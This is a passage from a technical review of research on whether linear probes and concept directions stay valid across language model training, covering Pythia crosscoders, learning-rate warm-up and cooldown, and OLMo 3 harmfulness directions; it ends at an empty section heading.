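The LLC uses the loss averaged over all tokens, which can look smooth even if many skills appear suddenly at different times.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such skills by splitting up the loss twice. They followed each token separately, and they divided the change in its loss between two checkpoints among many directions in the space of the weights. For a direction b, the share is approximately

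(b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · change in the weights)

plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped tokens whose shares changed at similar times.

They tested the method on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, but the model never gets a label for this.

| Tokens grouped by | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off |
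|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by direction | 97% | 36% |

The first comparison, unlike the second, somewhat favors the new method, because grouping along dozens of directions produces many more groups to pick the best from. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions kept had at least one group with a simple, hand-refined grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

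These are directions in the space of weights, not activations. A breakthrough along one of them means some tokens suddenly became easier to predict, and a concept direction may or may not have turned at the same time. But the result is evidence that important changes can happen between visible transitions. Hoogland and colleagues likewise expect only large-scale changes to produce plateaus in the LLC.

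### Does the geometry of activations change first?

If the LLC is too coarse, activations might give an earlier sign. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. The main measurement was RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy. It takes the singular values of the activation matrix, divides them by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and computes

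RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ)

If all the variation lies along two equally strong directions, RankMe is 2. In every model, RankMe collapsed within about the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar early collapse and expansion in Pythia and OLMo, followed by compression.

At every model size, the collapse came before the model could do addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication, which Billa classed as hard. On the easy tasks, the model often succeeded during the collapse. Billa concludes that on hard tasks the geometry of the activations changes before behaviour does, while the LLC only changes along with behaviour.

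The lead provides limited information because the collapse occurs at about the same early time on all eight tasks. Models learn the hard tasks late, so the collapse almost has to come first. In Pythia 2.8B, the low point on logical deduction problems came at step 32, tens of thousands of steps before the model made real progress on them. RankMe also did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

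The evidence on the LLC is even more limited. Billa measured it only in the smallest model, and the paper's two descriptions of the result are hard to reconcile. In the main text, the LLC peaks near step 400 and then declines, but according to a figure caption, it rises together with accuracy on modular arithmetic. If the main text is right, the peak also precedes every hard task and would count as an early sign by the standard Billa applied to RankMe.

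Billa's refitted probes are more relevant to concept directions. At the last checkpoint before a model passed 50% accuracy, a probe could predict individual answer tokens with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.99. Part of the gap between probe and model accuracy comes from the scoring, because the model had to get the whole answer right. In the smallest model, the probe for two-digit addition scored 0.75 per token. If errors were independent, that would give 0.42 for a three-digit answer, close to the model's score of 0.43. On copying five tokens, the same calculation gives 0.35 but the model scored zero, so the activations contained information that the model was not yet using.

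Neither result shows whether a probe trained before the collapse would work after the recovery. Billa fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, and RankMe stays the same if the whole space rotates, because a rotation does not change singular values.

### Would a stage boundary predict probe failure?

The LLC has the same blind spot, and the reason is simple enough to write down. Let Q be a rotation, and suppose every activation h in the residual stream becomes Qh. Each weight matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW, and each one that reads from it becomes WQᵀ. A reading layer then computes

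WQᵀ · Qh = Wh

which is what it computed before. The model gives the same output for every input, so its loss is unchanged.

Its LLC is also unchanged, even though an old probe may now perform at chance. Multiplying a weight matrix by a rotation preserves the sum of its squared entries, so any two settings of the weights stay the same distance apart. The samples around the new weights are therefore a rotated copy of those around the old ones, with the same losses, and the estimator gives the same estimate.

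This argument is exact for a transformer without normalisation. Stretches and shears would also leave such a model's outputs unchanged, because any invertible matrix can replace Q if its inverse replaces Qᵀ. Normalisation removes most of this extra freedom because it depends on the activation's length, but rotations preserve that length.

Layer normalisation, the usual kind in older models, complicates this. It subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, which singles out one direction that the rotation must leave unchanged. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The reading weights can compensate for this as long as no scale is zero, but distances between weights then change, and the LLC estimate may change slightly.

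Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer to do linear regression from examples in its context, and many scales in its final normalisation fell to zero between steps 40,000 and 320,000. The model's prediction came to depend on only a few coordinates. Rotating the activations at that normalisation without changing the outputs would require making some of those scales nonzero again, which could change the LLC.

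Whether training produces such rotations depends on the optimiser. As in the toy network, plain gradient descent does not push directly towards a pure rotation if the symmetry is exact. Neither does weight decay, because a rotation leaves the size of the weights unchanged. The space may still turn as a side effect of learning. Adam-type optimisers, the most common for transformers, rescale the update to each weight separately, so their updates depend on the choice of coordinates and generally include some rotation. Finding the size of that rotation requires a separate method, such as Procrustes alignment, because the LLC does not measure it.

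The LLC can also change while old probes keep working. Suppose a new attention head lowers the loss by writing only to previously unused dimensions. The LLC may rise, but the directions of existing concepts don't change, and probes that ignore the new dimensions give the same scores.

The boundaries are also a problem as warnings because each one is a pause in the LLC, and most of the change happens between them. In the small language model, the boundary at step 8,500 comes before the induction heads form and the one at 17,000 comes after. Even if their formation did break a probe, the probe would probably fail somewhere in the 8,500 steps between. It is reasonable to test a probe at a stage boundary, but there is little reason to expect it to fail there.

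### Testing probes on both sides of the transition

None of these studies fitted a probe before induction heads formed and then tested it unchanged afterwards. With a three-million-parameter model, the experiment would be cheap. One could save a checkpoint every 100 steps from 6,000 to 18,000 and follow three concepts:

| Concept | When it should become readable |
|---|---|
| The current token starts with a capital letter | before the transition |
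| The previous token started with a capital letter | mostly as previous-token heads form |
| The token that followed the last occurrence of this one started with a capital letter | as induction heads form |

For the second and third concepts, the positive and negative examples should use the same current tokens, or the probe could score well from the current token alone. An early probe for either concept would probably fail later, but only because it had little to learn from. The first concept is the real test because its direction exists throughout. If a probe from step 6,000 loses AUROC while a refitted one does not, either the direction has turned or the whole space has rotated. Procrustes alignment on held-out text would distinguish these two cases.

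The experiment also needs a control without induction heads, since the direction might have drifted just as far anyway. Filtering the training text is a better way to prevent them than using a one-layer model, which cannot form the circuit but also differs in other ways. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads did not form when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens, so the control can keep the same architecture. If the old probe for capital letters decays equally fast in both models, induction heads are not the cause. Faster decay in the model that forms them, mainly while they are forming, would be good evidence of a jump.

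## Pythia near step 1,000: most feature directions change together

The clearest claim of a jump in a real language model comes from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which followed tens of thousands of features through Pythia's pretraining and found that most of their directions changed drastically around step 1,000. Directions before that point were nearly orthogonal to those after it, which then turned slowly. If this is right, a probe fitted at step 500 would be useless by step 1,500, while one fitted at step 2,000 might last much longer.

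### One feature, 32 directions

To follow each feature through training, Ge and colleagues trained a single crosscoder on 32 checkpoints. For a token x, let aₜ(x) be the model's activation at checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature activations z:

z(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + c)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that one list:

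âₜ(x) = bₜ + Σᵢ zᵢ(x)·fᵢ,ₜ

Here fᵢ,ₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and the function σ sets weak feature activations to zero. Training finds the matrices Eₜ, the vectors fᵢ,ₜ and the offsets b and c that minimise

Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ·Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ(x)·‖fᵢ,ₜ‖)

As in a sparse autoencoder, one term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Ω levels off, so it penalises a strong feature only slightly more than a moderate one.

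The crosscoder can also represent a feature that exists at only some checkpoints. Suppose feature i responds to plural nouns, which the model represents at the end of training but not at step 0. Its activation is shared across checkpoints, so it is large on "keys" even at step 0. But a long vector fᵢ,ₜ at step 0 would add something irrelevant to the reconstruction and raise both terms of the loss, so training shrinks it towards zero. Ge and colleagues therefore measure the feature's strength at checkpoint t by the length of fᵢ,ₜ, which they call the decoder norm.

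They checked this measure with linear probes on a smaller crosscoder of 6,144 features. At every checkpoint, they fitted a new probe for each feature to predict from the model's activations whether that feature was active. The probe's error was lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.867, so the norm is a good guide to how well a linear probe can decode a feature. They did not compare the probes' directions with the crosscoder's, so the check doesn't cover the angles.

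The main crosscoders had 98,304 features for layer 6 of Pythia-160M and 32,768 for layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, both middle layers. The 32 checkpoints include all 20 saved before step 10,000 and 12 later ones.

### Features that fade and features that emerge

Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features existed in the random network before training, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Emergent features mostly started to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points, some gradually and others abruptly. Most of them then lasted for a long time.

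Simple features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when the start of an earlier pattern repeats, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That is surprisingly late, given that induction heads had formed by step 1,000 in smaller Pythia models.

The crosscoder itself may account for some of the delay, because it sometimes splits one concept into several features that exist at different stages of training. In Pythia-160M, three separate features responded to long texts with repeated patterns. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, but nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them. An abrupt start can therefore mean that one feature has replaced another for the same concept. Ge and colleagues found that such splitting is rare and mostly affects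 features that are active very often.

They suggest that pretraining shifts from statistical learning to feature learning. Early on, the model's predictions quickly approach the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the training loss approaches the lowest value those statistics allow. Further progress requires sparse features. Dimensionality, the measure from the toy models, fits this account. Its sum over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. In their view, the initialisation features make room for the emergent ones.

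The onset of new features near step 1,000 is well supported. It recurred in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and when the team trained the crosscoder on different text. But these replications measured decoder norms, and the evidence that directions turned comes from a single statistic for the large Pythia-160M crosscoder.

### The direction of a feature that does not exist yet

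That statistic covers only emergent features, which barely exist before step 1,000. The crosscoder still assigns them directions at those early steps because its design leaves even inactive features with a small positive decoder norm. If these early directions are only noise, near-orthogonality is expected in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions.

Unrelated parts of a feature's vector could hide a real early direction. Suppose the vector at step 512 has a component of 0.02 along the feature's later direction and an unrelated remainder of length 0.1. Its cosine with the later direction is about 0.2, so the vector appears to turn by 79 degrees even though the part that belongs to the feature has not turned.

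Agreement among the early directions would also be inconclusive. Ge and colleagues start the crosscoder with identical decoder vectors for all checkpoints, so the early directions of an absent feature could resemble one another because training barely changed them. They also describe their statistic as the average projection of one decoder vector onto another. Unless both vectors are first scaled to length 1, a projection can be small either because the vectors are nearly orthogonal or because the projected vector is short.

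To measure how long features last, the team counted a feature as present only where its decoder norm exceeded 0.3. Applying the same cut-off to the angles would remove most comparisons across step 1,000, because few emergent features would pass it before that step.

A fair test needs features that are strong on both sides. Some initialisation features may qualify, because they fade gradually instead of vanishing at step 1,000. Other candidates come from Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, who trained a crosscoder on three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, from roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would fall if they set each feature to zero. They then divided each feature's effect among the three checkpoints:

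share at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / (sum of |effect| over all three)

| What the feature responds to | Step 500 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

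The first two features matter both before and after step 1,000, so each should have a meaningful direction at steps 500 and 2,000. The cosine between a feature's directions at those two steps would be much better evidence of a turn than any number of emergent features. The shares in the table measure importance and don't depend on the angle.

### A gap in the checkpoints, in the middle of warm-up

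*Pythia* (2023) added early checkpoints so that others could study this period. There are checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 but none in between, so the change cannot be dated more closely.

The gaps do not rule out a jump. If directions really turned by 90 degrees somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000, they averaged at least 0.06 degrees per step. Another 90 degrees over the rest of training would average only 0.0006 degrees per step, about a hundred times slower. But a jump must also be fast compared with the training before it. That comparison is difficult because a feature with no real early direction has no earlier rate of turning.

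More checkpoints could at least narrow down when features start. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) published a new Pythia-160M run, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*. If it includes checkpoints between steps 512 and 2,000, a crosscoder trained on them could show whether features start together or one after another.

The change also falls within the learning-rate warm-up, which ends at step 1,430, or 1% of the way through training, according to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the learning rate summed over each interval for a linear warm-up, where one unit equals one step at the peak learning rate.

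| Interval | Number of steps | Summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 512 | 512 | 92 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 488 | 258 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 935 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |

By this measure, the model gets almost three times as much training between steps 512 and 1,000 as in all the steps before. Warm-up alone could therefore make everything appear to speed up near step 1,000. But if warm-up were the only cause, directions should change even more between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and about as much again over the next thousand steps. Ge and colleagues found that directions rotated more slowly after the turning point. This slowdown begins while the learning rate is still rising, so the learning rate alone explains the pattern poorly.

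Warm-up may still influence when the change happens. He and colleagues tested this by training two Pythia-style models with 31 million parameters, one with the usual warm-up and one with a warm-up of 715 steps. They followed the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In both runs, its features changed most by the checkpoint at step 1,024.

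However, the checkpoints were too far apart to detect the expected shift. The run with the short warm-up reaches the same summed learning rate at step 724 as the ordinary run does at step 1,024. A change that moved from step 1,024 to step 724 would still fall between the checkpoints at 512 and 1,024, so the two runs would look the same.

Other runs in the same experiment suggest that the learning rate does matter. Making the output matrix learn four times as fast moved its largest change to the step 512 checkpoint, and making it learn a quarter as fast moved the change to step 2,048. Each condition had only one training run, but the changes came in the expected order.

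### What else changes around this time

Several independent measurements also show a large change early in Pythia's training. Bayazit and colleagues gave the same sentences to different checkpoints of Pythia-1B and compared the middle-layer activations. The similarities changed markedly between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (about steps 64 to 2,000). Over the same period, the model's accuracy at choosing the grammatical verb form rose from near chance to over 90%.

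This is consistent with a turning point at step 1,000, but the window is wide. Similarity between whole activations can also fall without any concept direction changing, for example because new features appear.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* divides pretraining into three phases, based on how many dimensions the activations occupy:

1. In the first phase, which coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, activations collapse onto a few dominant directions.
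2. They then spread out into two to three times as many dimensions, while the model's predictions come to match short sequences in its training text.
3. Finally, they contract unevenly, keeping their variation along the main directions, and the model gets better at questions that require long contexts.

The boundary between the first two phases is close to the crosscoder's turning point. Warm-up is an obvious possible cause here too, but the researchers reproduced all three phases in a small linear model that needed only two conditions: some classes are much more common than others, and there are fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, so the phases may not result from the learning-rate schedule.

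This timeline seems to conflict with the idea that statistical learning comes before step 1,000, partly because the two studies looked at sequences of different lengths. Ge and colleagues measured how well the model had learned single tokens and pairs, while the three-phase study compared the model's predictions with those from the longest matching sequence in the training text. A model can finish learning pairs early and still be memorising longer sequences much later.

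A different approach is to ask when training puts pressure on a concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, fitted probes at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Let U hold the k directions that a probe uses, and let g be the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. They computed the share of the squared gradient that falls within the probe's directions:

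share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

With d activation dimensions, k random directions would capture k/d on average. The comparison with that baseline is

engagement = log₂(share ÷ (k/d))

Concept energy is the engagement of the concept probe minus that of a control probe trained on arbitrary labels. In Pythia-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, a random direction captures 1/2,048 of the squared gradient. If the concept probe's direction captures eight times that share and the control probe's direction captures twice that share, their engagements are 3 and 1, so the concept energy is 2.

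Concept energy for parts of speech, named entities and other categories mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. The researchers also tracked five measures of word statistics, for a total of 12 concepts. Energy reached its first peak before decodability rose fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and nine in Pythia-1B. But when the researchers dated energy by the step at which half of its total had accumulated, instead of by its first peak, energy came first for only four concepts in each model.

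For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, decodability rose fastest around step 297 and the model's grammatical accuracy around step 1,414. Accuracy rose fastest between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 1,414 is the geometric mean of the two, so its closeness to the end of warm-up at step 1,430 is a coincidence.

The output matrix also reorganised at about this time. He and colleagues trained crosscoders on its rows, one row per token, and scored each period by six kinds of change, including changes in the strength and direction of features. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, these changes coincided most strongly between steps 512 and about 1,600. Of 21 crosscoders with various settings, 20 gave the same window. However, measurements made without a crosscoder showed that the matrix's main directions moved most a little earlier, by step 256 or 512.

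The same study shows how much a crosscoder's features can depend on which checkpoints it includes. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features were strong early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% in a crosscoder trained only on checkpoints from step 256 onward. The initialisation features that Ge and colleagues found could also depend on the choice of checkpoints, since 11 of their 32 come before step 1,000. When they checked their results with half as many checkpoints, they used every other one, so they still included the earliest part of training.

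| Measurement | When it changes in Pythia | Could a whole-space rotation explain it? | Could new features explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of crosscoder features | near step 1,000 | yes | yes, if the early directions are noise |
| Similarity of activations | steps 64 to 2,000 | yes | yes |
| Number of dimensions in use | falls during warm-up, then rises | no | the rise, yes |
| Concept energy | mostly peaks from step 64 to 1,000 | no | yes |
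| Features of the output matrix | steps 512 to 1,600 | not alone | yes |

A rotation of the whole space cannot explain the changes in concept energy, because it would turn the gradients and the probe's directions together. Rotation alone also could not produce the output matrix result, because that score requires features to change in strength as well as direction. The measurements are good evidence that Pythia changes a lot before step 2,000, but all of them could have occurred without any established concept direction turning.

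The evidence from the OLMo models is less clear. In OLMo-1B, Bayazit and colleagues found a first shift at 2 billion tokens, a second at 4 billion and a consolidation near 33 billion, after which the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. In OLMo-2 7B, He and colleagues found that the output matrix changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but that window was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Ge and colleagues could not repeat their analysis on OLMo because it has too few early checkpoints. It is too early to expect one shared turning point in every pretraining run, let alone at the same step.

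### Did the whole space turn?

Ge and colleagues compared directions without first aligning the checkpoints, so their statistic cannot exclude a whole-space rotation.

The output matrix provides an indirect check because it is in effect a set of about 50,000 linear probes, one for each vocabulary token. He and colleagues took the last layer's activations from one checkpoint of Pythia-1B and decoded them with the output matrix from another. The table shows how the next-token loss changed, in nats, when they replaced a checkpoint's own matrix with the one from step 1,000. A negative number means better predictions.

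| Activations from | English text | Text in nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Step 256 | +0.73 | −1.50 |
| Step 512 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Applying the later matrix to the earlier activations slightly improved the predictions. If the whole space had turned by anything close to 90 degrees between steps 512 and 1,000, the matrix would have been useless on those activations. The result was similar in Pythia-160M, where the crosscoder directions had seemed to turn. This check uses the last layer, while the crosscoder uses a middle one, but all layers add to the same residual stream, so a rotation of the whole stream should affect both.

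The check is limited, though, because much of the model's success this early in training comes from learned token frequencies, and a few dominant directions could carry that information. The rest of the space might have rotated with little effect on the loss.

Subject number, which decides between "is" and "are", behaves differently. He and colleagues tested whether "are" scored higher than "is" after openings such as "The keys to the cabinet". They compared the model's choice with that of a refitted probe and with the best result from other checkpoints' output matrices, excluding the final checkpoint's.

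| Accuracy on subject number at step 512 | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| The checkpoint's own output matrix | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best output matrix from another checkpoint | 0.49 | 0.49 |

By step 2,000, both models' own output matrices chose correctly every time. This concept already had a usable direction before step 1,000, but the later output matrices, which worked on later activations, failed on activations from step 512. This is the best hint in Pythia that an established direction turned relative to the rest of the space.

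This is only a hint because accuracy depends on the threshold. Half of the test sentences have singular subjects, so an output matrix that always predicted "is" would also have an accuracy of 0.50, even if its scores ranked every plural sentence above every singular one. The AUROC of the later matrices on the step-512 activations would show whether the direction or only the threshold was wrong.

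## OLMo 3 and Apertus: late training stages and learning-rate cooldown

The change in Pythia near step 1,000 came while the learning rate was still rising. Late in training, developers lower the learning rate and usually switch to better data at about the same time. Either of these could make a probe fitted earlier stop working.

### What changes at each stage of OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released checkpoints and data from every stage of training. The 7-billion-parameter model goes through three training stages before instruction tuning.

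| Stage | Text | Tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion | rises for 2,000 steps, then falls gradually to 10% of its peak |
| Midtraining | the best pretraining text, plus maths, code, questions and instructions | 100 billion | falls linearly |
| Long-context extension | long documents mixed with midtraining text | 50 billion | falls linearly |

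Post-training follows and consists of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 Instruct is one of the resulting models.

The data change abruptly between stages, but within pretraining the learning rate falls so gradually that there is no separate cooldown.

### Harmfulness directions in 39 checkpoints

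A 2026 study followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of this model, from its random starting weights to Instruct. The researchers used seven categories of harmful prompt: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they took the difference of means between 1,000 harmful prompts and a matching set of harmless instructions. They used layer 15 of 32 throughout, where a general harm direction had the highest AUROC in the finished model.

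They then computed the cosine between the directions at every pair of checkpoints. It fell steadily as the checkpoints got further apart in training, but the directions also formed three groups of similar directions: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the finished base model, and post-training. In all seven categories, the largest single shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. After that the directions changed little. This matches what *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found for a different concept in Olmo models.

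The researchers warn that their checkpoints are unevenly spaced, every 1,000 steps at first, then every 10,000, then every 100,000. This spacing can make steady drift look like a block in such a matrix. If the cosine fell by 2% with every 10,000 steps, the checkpoints from 10,000 to 90,000 steps would all have cosines of at least 0.85 with one another, but those at 100,000 and 900,000 steps would have a cosine of only 0.20.

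They answer that the boundaries between the pretraining blocks fall inside runs of evenly spaced checkpoints. This is a good reply to the worry about spacing, but it also counts against a link between these boundaries and training stages, because every evenly spaced run lies within a single stage. A boundary inside such a run therefore cannot be the switch to midtraining data.

The study also has no checkpoint between step 900,000 and the end of pretraining, near step 1.4 million. The learning rate falls from roughly 30% of its peak to 10% in that interval, and a jump there would be impossible to date. The researchers also did not know how many steps separate the two checkpoints used to measure the shift at supervised fine-tuning, so they could not calculate how much the directions turned per step. That shift is large, but it may or may not have been fast.

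### Why all seven categories moved together

The seven directions changed at nearly the same times. The researchers attribute this to changes in the whole representation rather than in each concept separately. Their best evidence is that the average harmless activation moved at the same times as the harmful ones.

The similarity between the directions themselves is weaker evidence, because each one subtracts an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations for violence, privacy and harmless prompts were equally long and at right angles to one another, the violence and privacy directions would have a cosine of 0.5 purely because both subtract the harmless average. If that average moves, both directions move with it. This may partly explain why the seven categories already had a recognisable arrangement in the random network.

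The arrangement of the directions relative to one another changed most between the start and step 100,000, then stayed fairly stable while the individual directions kept turning. A rotation of the whole space would turn the directions while preserving their arrangement. The study did not align the checkpoints, so it is unclear whether a single map between them would account for the turns. But rotation can't fully explain the changes at supervised fine-tuning, when the privacy and hate-speech directions moved closer to the general harm direction.

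### High scores from a random network

On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 before training. Even random weights give different words different activations, so a difference of means can separate the datasets by words that are common in one and rare in the other.

To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. Early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed near its ceiling for violence and privacy. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the same structure. The random network scored near chance on these pairs, and AUROC mostly rose through training, as expected. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, the high early scores returned, so the directions must have been sensitive to sentence structure as well as to words.

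### Old directions on later checkpoints

The study also tested frozen directions from several checkpoints on all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked well throughout pretraining but got worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onward worked on both later pretraining and post-trained checkpoints. The largest turn in the matrix therefore did not stop these later directions from working, at least as measured by AUROC.

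The test used the original prompts with all their word cues. The direction from the random network cannot have represented harm, yet it reached a high AUROC on late checkpoints after doing badly on early ones, so little can be concluded from this test.

A control experiment suggests how this could happen. The researchers shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 20 times and computed a direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, about chance level, but at late checkpoints individual directions could score very high or very low.

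When a model separates two datasets very clearly, almost any direction tilted slightly towards the difference between them will score well, even one fitted to shuffled labels. For example, suppose the classes lie 8 standard deviations apart, the activations vary equally in 200 dimensions, and each shuffled group has 1,000 prompts. One group will typically get about 11 more harmful prompts than the expected 500. That gives the fitted direction a cosine of about 0.27 with the true one and an AUROC of 0.94 (or 0.06, if the imbalance goes the other way). If the classes are only 2 standard deviations apart, the same imbalance gives an AUROC of 0.54. A frozen direction should therefore have to beat shuffled-label directions at the same checkpoint, not just an AUROC of 0.5.

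As a stricter test, the researchers steered Instruct by adding directions from six checkpoints to its activations. Without steering, Instruct refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made its output incoherent, and rescaling them did not make refusals controllable. Directions from about step 100,000 onward had modest, predictable effects, and those from post-training checkpoints had much stronger effects. Adding the harm direction sometimes raised refusals to nearly 100%, while subtracting it lowered them only a little. Refusal is an imperfect measure because a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

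Step 100,000 is about 7% of the way through pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer the finished version of the same model with trait directions from much earlier steps. The two results are compatible because the studies differ in concepts, prompts and measures of success, but step 100,000 now seems specific to this setup.

### What a cooldown does to the weights

OLMo 3 lowers its learning rate gradually, so a schedule with a separate cooldown is easier to study. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of training and then falls quickly. The loss stays fairly high during the constant phase and drops sharply during the cooldown.

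Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by picturing the loss as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A simple case has one weight x across the valley and one weight y along the river:

L(x, y) = γx²/2 − y

Here γ sets how steep the sides are. With learning rate η and gradient noise of variance σ² across the valley, each training step does this:

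x ← (1 − ηγ)x + η·(noise)

y ← y + η

The noise pushes x up the sides, and the slope pulls it back. When the two balance, x has a variance of about ησ²/(2γ), so a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduces both this variance and the extra loss from being up the sides tenfold. Progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates, so it slows during the cooldown but doesn't stop.

Wen and colleagues prove corresponding results for more general valleys, although their proof for noisy training assumes a straight river. To check this in real training, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would between opposite sides of a valley, but fell smoothly along a cooldown.

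Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, found more support in a 210-million-parameter model. They plotted the loss along the line from the start of the cooldown to its end, and along the path of ten ordinary optimiser steps. The plots showed a valley early in the cooldown and a basin by the end. The optimiser steps were almost at right angles to the start-to-end line, so most of the movement in any few steps went across the valley.

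Dremov and colleagues also ran nine cooldowns from one checkpoint, changing only the order of the data. Schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer produced more varied models, while those that cut it early produced more consistent models that were further from the best solution. The best schedules balanced these two effects. The researchers also looked for improvements in the model's features but reached no useful conclusions, and they say it remains unclear how the model's internal mechanisms change.

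### Less noise or a turned direction?

The river picture leads to predictions for probes if noise in the weights carries over to the activations. That noise would scatter the activations within each class, and a cooldown would reduce the scatter. For example, if two classes have means 4 apart and each has a variance of 1, plus 0.5 from weight noise, cutting the noise variance tenfold would raise the accuracy of a well-aimed probe from 0.95 to 0.97, because the classes would overlap less.

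Weight noise would also disturb the concept direction. Suppose that while the learning rate is constant, each measured direction is the true direction plus an independent error half as long, and that the cooldown cuts the variance of this error to a tenth. The table compares this case with one where the cooldown also turns the true direction by 45 degrees.

| Directions compared | Cosine, less noise only | Cosine, less noise and a 45° turn |
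|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints from the constant phase | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One from the constant phase, one after cooldown | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Two separate cooldowns from the same checkpoint | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the cooldown only removes noise, a concept direction from an earlier checkpoint should match the cooled model's direction more closely than it matches the direction from another checkpoint in the constant learning-rate phase. If the cooldown actually rotates the direction, the match would be worse. This is easy to check as long as the intervals between checkpoints are short enough that ordinary drift doesn't hide the difference.

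There is some reason to expect a turn as well. Wen and colleagues suggest that the river corresponds to predictable tokens, such as facts, and the steep sides to uncertain ones. They tested this in a toy language where each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the best solution, the steepness contributed by a city is

U = 1 − Σ(probability of each name)²

A city where 90% of residents have one name and 10% another has U = 0.18, compared with 0.90 for a city with ten equally common names. In their account, the constant phase mainly teaches the model predictable tokens, and the cooldown improves its probabilities for uncertain ones. By that logic, a truth direction, which depends on stored facts, might barely change in a cooldown, while a direction for tone or style could change more. Tracking both kinds of direction through a cooldown could test this speculation.

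Existing measurements of geometry don't settle the matter. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models and measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which is the RankMe formula applied to weights. Changing the learning rate slightly lowered the rank in smaller models and slightly raised it in larger ones. According to the main text, lowering the learning rate to 0% or 1% of its peak by the end of training had little effect, while stopping at 10% kept the rank higher, though the changes are minimal according to a figure caption. Like RankMe, effective rank doesn't detect rotation.

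### Probes carried through Apertus's cooldown

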